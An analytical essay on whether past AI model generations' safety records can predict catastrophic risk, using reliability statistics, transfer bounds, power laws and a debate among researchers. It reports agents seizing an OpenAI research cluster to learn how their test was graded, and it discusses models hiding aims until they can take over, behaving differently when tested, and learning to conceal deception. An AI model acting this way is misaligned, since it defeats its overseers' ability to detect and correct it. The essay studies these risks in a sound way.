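Littlewood and Strigini, who worked out what failure-free hours imply about the next hour, applied the same reasoning to whole products. Suppose that each new product succeeds with the same unknown probability s, and that every value of s is equally plausible beforehand. The chance of n successes in a row is sⁿ, so after n successes each value of s gets a weight proportional to sⁿ. The expected chance that the next product succeeds is the average of s over these weights:

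∫ sⁿ⁺¹ ds / ∫ sⁿ ds = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Extending the calculation to the next k products gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that all of them succeed.

| Successes so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Chance that the next fails | Chance that the next ten all succeed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
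| 5 | 86% | 1 in 7 | 38% | 45% |
| 10 | 92% | 1 in 12 | 52% | 26% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 in 22 | 68% | 14% |

None of the 13 generations has caused a catastrophe, so the formula gives a 1 in 15 chance that the next one will. Someone who knew only that 13 products of some unknown sort had all succeeded should expect this chance of failure, but it is not a realistic estimate of the danger. As with failure-free hours, the answer also depends on the prior. For example, using the Jeffreys prior reduces the chance of failure after ten successes from 1 in 12 to 1 in 22.

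With either prior, a short record can't support a claim of high safety. Under the formula, the expected chance of failure falls to one in 10,000 only after 9,998 successes. At ten generations a year, that would take about a thousand years.

The definition of failure matters as much as the definition of a generation. If attacking an outside company counts as failure, at least one OpenAI model has already failed, and a formula that assumes no failures no longer applies.

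### Why the generations are not exchangeable

The formula requires the products to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. For example, if someone shuffled the test results for 13 batches of light bulbs from one factory, nobody could put them back in order. Successive model generations are not exchangeable, because anyone who used GPT-3 and GPT-6 for five minutes could tell which came first.

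As models become more capable, new failures become possible. GPT-3 never broke into a company's servers, but it lacked the ability to, so its clean record is not evidence that a capable model would refrain. Suppose that only the latest three of the 13 generations were capable of such a break-in and that none of them attempted one. Then n is 3, and the chance that the next model also refrains falls from 93% to 80%. For a failure that no model has yet been capable of, n is zero and the formula gives 50%, which reflects only the starting assumption that every success rate was equally plausible.

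More capable models could be safer if safety methods improve faster than capabilities, just as airliners became safer while becoming larger and more complicated. The formula would then overestimate the risk. The count of past successes can't show whether the risk is rising or falling.

Extra queries to old models don't solve this problem. Suppose that failure rates vary from one generation to the next, with a standard deviation of τ on a logarithmic scale (base 10), and that developers measure each rate with a standard error of e. If they forecast the next generation's rate from the average of g earlier ones, the standard error of the forecast is

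√[τ² × (1 + 1/g) + e²/g]

More queries reduce e but not τ. If τ is 0.5, a typical generation differs from the average by a factor of about three. In that case, with four earlier generations and an e of 0.1, the 95% range for the next model's rate extends by a factor of 12.6 in each direction. Unlimited queries to all four would reduce e to zero, but the factor only to 12.5.

This calculation still assumes that the generations are exchangeable. That may be roughly right for common kinds of misbehaviour between successive generations, since their rates in ChatGPT conversations were usually similar from one model to the next. The assumption is much less plausible for a failure that becomes possible only when models reach a new level of skill.

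### When evidence can carry over

Old evidence can still be useful when a system changes. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this ignores useful evidence. They start instead from "confidence in improvement", the assessor's probability, φ, that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. The system, the place where people use it, or both may have changed.

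The main example is a driverless car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car will cause no more than one death per 100 million miles in the new city. It is already 90% confident, for each city, that the car meets a stricter target of one death per 10 billion miles. It is also 95% confident (φ = 0.95) that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one.

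If the company ignored the old city, it would need to drive about 75 million miles without a death in the new one. The formula of Salako and colleagues shows how driving in the old city changes that requirement.

| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

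A longer record in the old city helps at first, but past a certain point it makes the new city harder to approve. Salako and colleagues always calculate the worst case consistent with what the assessor has said. A car that exactly met the stricter target would have only a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, so a record that good suggests the car is even safer than the target in the old city. But nothing the assessor has said rules out the possibility that the car is extremely safe in the old city and only just too dangerous in the new one. As the old city's record grows, this possibility gets more weight.

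Such a belief is quite reasonable for AI models, although Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that it is unreasonable, as it is for most engineered systems. An old model may have an almost perfect record because it wasn't capable of the failure, while its successor is. Billions more safe replies from the old model would only make that explanation more likely.

The result also requires that, in both the old and the new situation, each trial has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, and that there have been no failures so far. Confidence in improvement must also be high. In the car example, if φ is below the 90% confidence that the car meets its target, it does not affect the number of miles required.

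The value of φ must be based on evidence, such as how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. Salako and colleagues describe several situations that could justify a high value, and developers' evidence about new models fits some of these situations better than others.

A repaired system is identical to the old one except that engineers have removed known faults. A software patch can fit this description, though patches sometimes introduce new faults. Training a new model changes behaviour everywhere at once, so the result is not a repaired system in this sense.

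A new model may also be built by a better process. Developers often say that they have improved their safety training, and they may be right. But six of the seven kinds of ChatGPT misbehaviour in the earlier comparison were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. OpenAI measured 20 kinds in all, and none of the seven is a catastrophe. Still, this record can't justify 95% confidence that the next model will be no worse on any particular kind of misbehaviour.

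A stress test can also justify confidence if it uses the same kinds of task as real use but includes more of the difficult ones. A system that passes should do at least as well in service. This requires testers to know which tasks are difficult, but results on OpenAI's hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of large changes in harmful content only about half the time. The system must also behave the same way on a given task in testing and in service, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may not.

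The old record carries over best when a developer keeps the same model and adds a safeguard, such as a monitor that can only block actions. Every failure that gets past the monitor would also have happened without it, so φ can be close to 100%. But this argument applies only while the model stays the same. Developers usually introduce a new model with new tools and new uses, so both the system and its environment change, and the old record provides little evidence about the new combination.

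### Would earlier models reveal the danger?

Statistics from past model generations are weak evidence about a much more capable model. But developers also investigate failures and fix their causes. Researchers disagree about whether developers will learn enough from the failures of earlier models to prevent a catastrophe later.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread gradually over decades. They argue that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

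Driverless cars are an example of development in successive stages. Developers spent more than two decades improving the cars because safety limited how far each stage could expand on the last. Companies with worse safety records fell behind. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, expects capabilities to keep growing continuously, so that developers have "more than one chance to get it right". He expects accidents to become more serious well before any model could kill everyone. For there to be no warning, he argues, a model would have to develop secret aims, care only about taking over, and wait for a later generation to act. Every model in between would also have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

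Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in the book that Barak was reviewing. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. *A Closer Look at Before And After*, their online supplement to the book, divides the future into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. Developers have to make AI safe in the first period, using methods that must still work in the second, when nobody can test them without risking everyone's lives.

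Using earlier model generations as trials for later ones has been compared to choosing a dictator by first making a colleague the mock dictator of a town. The colleague may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can take the job away, so good behavior there is little evidence of what the same person would do with an army. Likewise, a model that can't take over has a good reason to cooperate whatever its aims are, but a later model that can take over may not have that reason.

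Barak replies that many such colleagues will hold real jobs of growing importance, and that developers would see how each one behaved before promoting the next. Yudkowsky answers that even with a gradual path between the two periods, safety methods must still work in conditions where nobody has tried them.

A gradual increase in capability could still produce a sudden failure. Suppose each model in a series would try to take over only if it estimated its chance of success to be at least 50%. The first four models estimate their chances at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and none of them tries. The fifth estimates its chance at 50% and tries.

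Barak objects that this treats AI as a single agent with a single goal. There would be many copies of many models from several companies, and some would probably misjudge their chances and get caught. If ten generations each had an independent 90% chance of hiding such aims, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 35%. But their chances may not be independent. A commenter on Barak's post suggests that all models above some level of skill might hide their aims reliably. Developers could then study only the less skilled models, which may differ from the others in important ways.

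The July 2026 break-in was a serious failure that people survived and could study, which is some evidence for Barak's prediction that such failures would occur. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had told Barak that he did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over a data centre and then get caught. He said that if this happened repeatedly, developers would have several opportunities to learn. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI found out. This only partly matches the scenario Kokotajlo described, because most of the agents seem to have wanted information about how their test was graded, not power.

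The case of the internal model was less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor because the model had not been released, so it had never had to earn customers' trust in less important work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a broader objection. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would make limits based on today's pace of adoption irrelevant.

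The break-in doesn't settle the argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, who allow for many early failures but doubt that the fixes will keep working. Barak suggests studying which safety methods continue to work as models grow, which would give developers the most useful evidence they could collect now. If a method designed for one generation still worked, unchanged, on the next five, that would support Barak's side, though none of those tests could involve a model able to take over. A review in Lawfare called their book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

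### Do small failures predict severe ones?

Both arguments depend partly on how small failures relate to severe ones. If severe failures were just rarer versions of small ones, developers could use the small ones to estimate the rate of severe failures before any occurred. Forecasting the most dangerous of many queries is a different problem, because the failure stays the same and only the number of queries grows.

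Seismologists extrapolate over severity. Each increase of one in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, so small earthquakes help to predict how often large ones occur. The equivalent for AI would be a power law, in which the yearly number of incidents that cost at least s is

N(s) = C × s^(−a)

Here C is a constant and a determines how quickly incidents become rarer as the cost rises.

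Suppose that AI causes 100 incidents a year costing at least $10,000, and that ten of these cost at least $100,000. Each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer, so a is 1. A cost of $1 billion is five tenfold steps above $10,000, so the law predicts 100/10⁵ such incidents a year, or one every 1,000 years.

The uncertainty is large even if the law is exactly right. With k incidents, the standard error of a is about a/√k, which is 0.1 if a is 1 and there are 100 incidents. The 95% interval for a then runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. A billion-dollar incident would happen once in 100 years if a is 0.8, and once in 10,000 years if a is 1.2.

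The error could be much bigger if severe incidents have a different cause. Suppose another kind of failure produces no small incidents but causes a billion-dollar one every 50 years on average. The true rate of billion-dollar incidents would then be about 21 times the predicted rate. A year of data would have a 98% chance of containing no sign of this, and the small incidents would still fit the law.

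Extrapolating from small failures to severe ones requires both to have the same causes in the same proportions. It also requires a consistent measure of severity, fairly complete records and a risk that is stable over time. Current AI data don't meet these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, which are a biased selection. If journalists ignore most small incidents, severe ones will look more common relative to small ones than they are, and the extrapolated rate will be too high. If models become more capable every few months, a rate estimated from last year's data may be too low.

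Older technologies give mixed evidence on whether small failures predict severe ones. The share of jet accidents that are fatal has changed too much over the decades for a fixed ratio to forecast fatal accidents accurately. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes as a whole. In both cases, small failures indicated the direction of the change in severe ones, but not its size.

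For AI, whether small failures help predict serious ones probably depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong files once in 100,000 actions. If a company gives it access to the files that run a hospital, the same mistake becomes much more harmful. The old rate is still a reasonable first guess at how often it will happen, because the cause is the same and only the access has changed.

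Small mistakes are much less informative about a model that is deliberately waiting to misbehave. Such a model might make fewer of them than an honest one, because it has a reason to seem trustworthy. The rate at which it invents facts in ordinary conversations would be almost no evidence of its plans.

Training can weaken the connection further. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Operators notice evident failures and fix them, but a hidden failure may go unnoticed until an emergency. The author warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns evident failures into hidden ones.

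Suppose a model acts deceptively 100 times in every million tasks, and its developer detects every case. The developer then trains the model not to deceive. The training eliminates 80 of the cases and teaches the model to hide another 15, leaving five that the developer can still detect. The measured rate falls by 95%, but the true rate falls by only 80%. If the developer repeated the process, the measured rate could reach zero while the model still deceived people.

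One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming expects that, by default, observed misbehaviour will fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, and that this will look like progress. Another critic asked developers to nearly eliminate the failures they already know about, such as deleted codebases, before building more capable models. Doing so would show that developers can control the easier cases, but not that they have found the hidden ones.

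The July break-in is the best available case for testing whether small failures give warning of larger ones. The agents' earlier unauthorised messages had the same causes as the attack. The misbehaviour rates OpenAI measured in ChatGPT conversations had no such connection to the attack. One case can't show how often severe failures have visible precursors.

### Published estimates of catastrophic risk

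In mature industries, companies routinely estimate residual risk, which is the risk that remains after their precautions. In December 2025, a reliability engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate. Some of the companies' leaders have given or implied personal estimates of the danger from AI, but these are opinions about the whole field and don't measure the risk from releasing a particular model.

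The engineer took the figure of 5% to 10% for the chance of human extinction from the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. By comparison, a well-run refinery accepts at most about a one in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one hazard. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a one in 270 chance of killing the crew. These figures are hard to compare directly because the survey asked about AI as a whole and the refinery figure covers one hazard for one year, but extinction is also far worse than a single death.

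Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the survey figure as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. The two argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but not evidence that the risk is small.

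A numerical limit on the risk of extinction has one precedent. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the MIRI engineer quotes, Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of this was higher than three in a million. By the rule of three, showing from a record alone that the risk was within that limit would take a million exchangeable trials without a catastrophe. The physicists did not need trials because they understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer.
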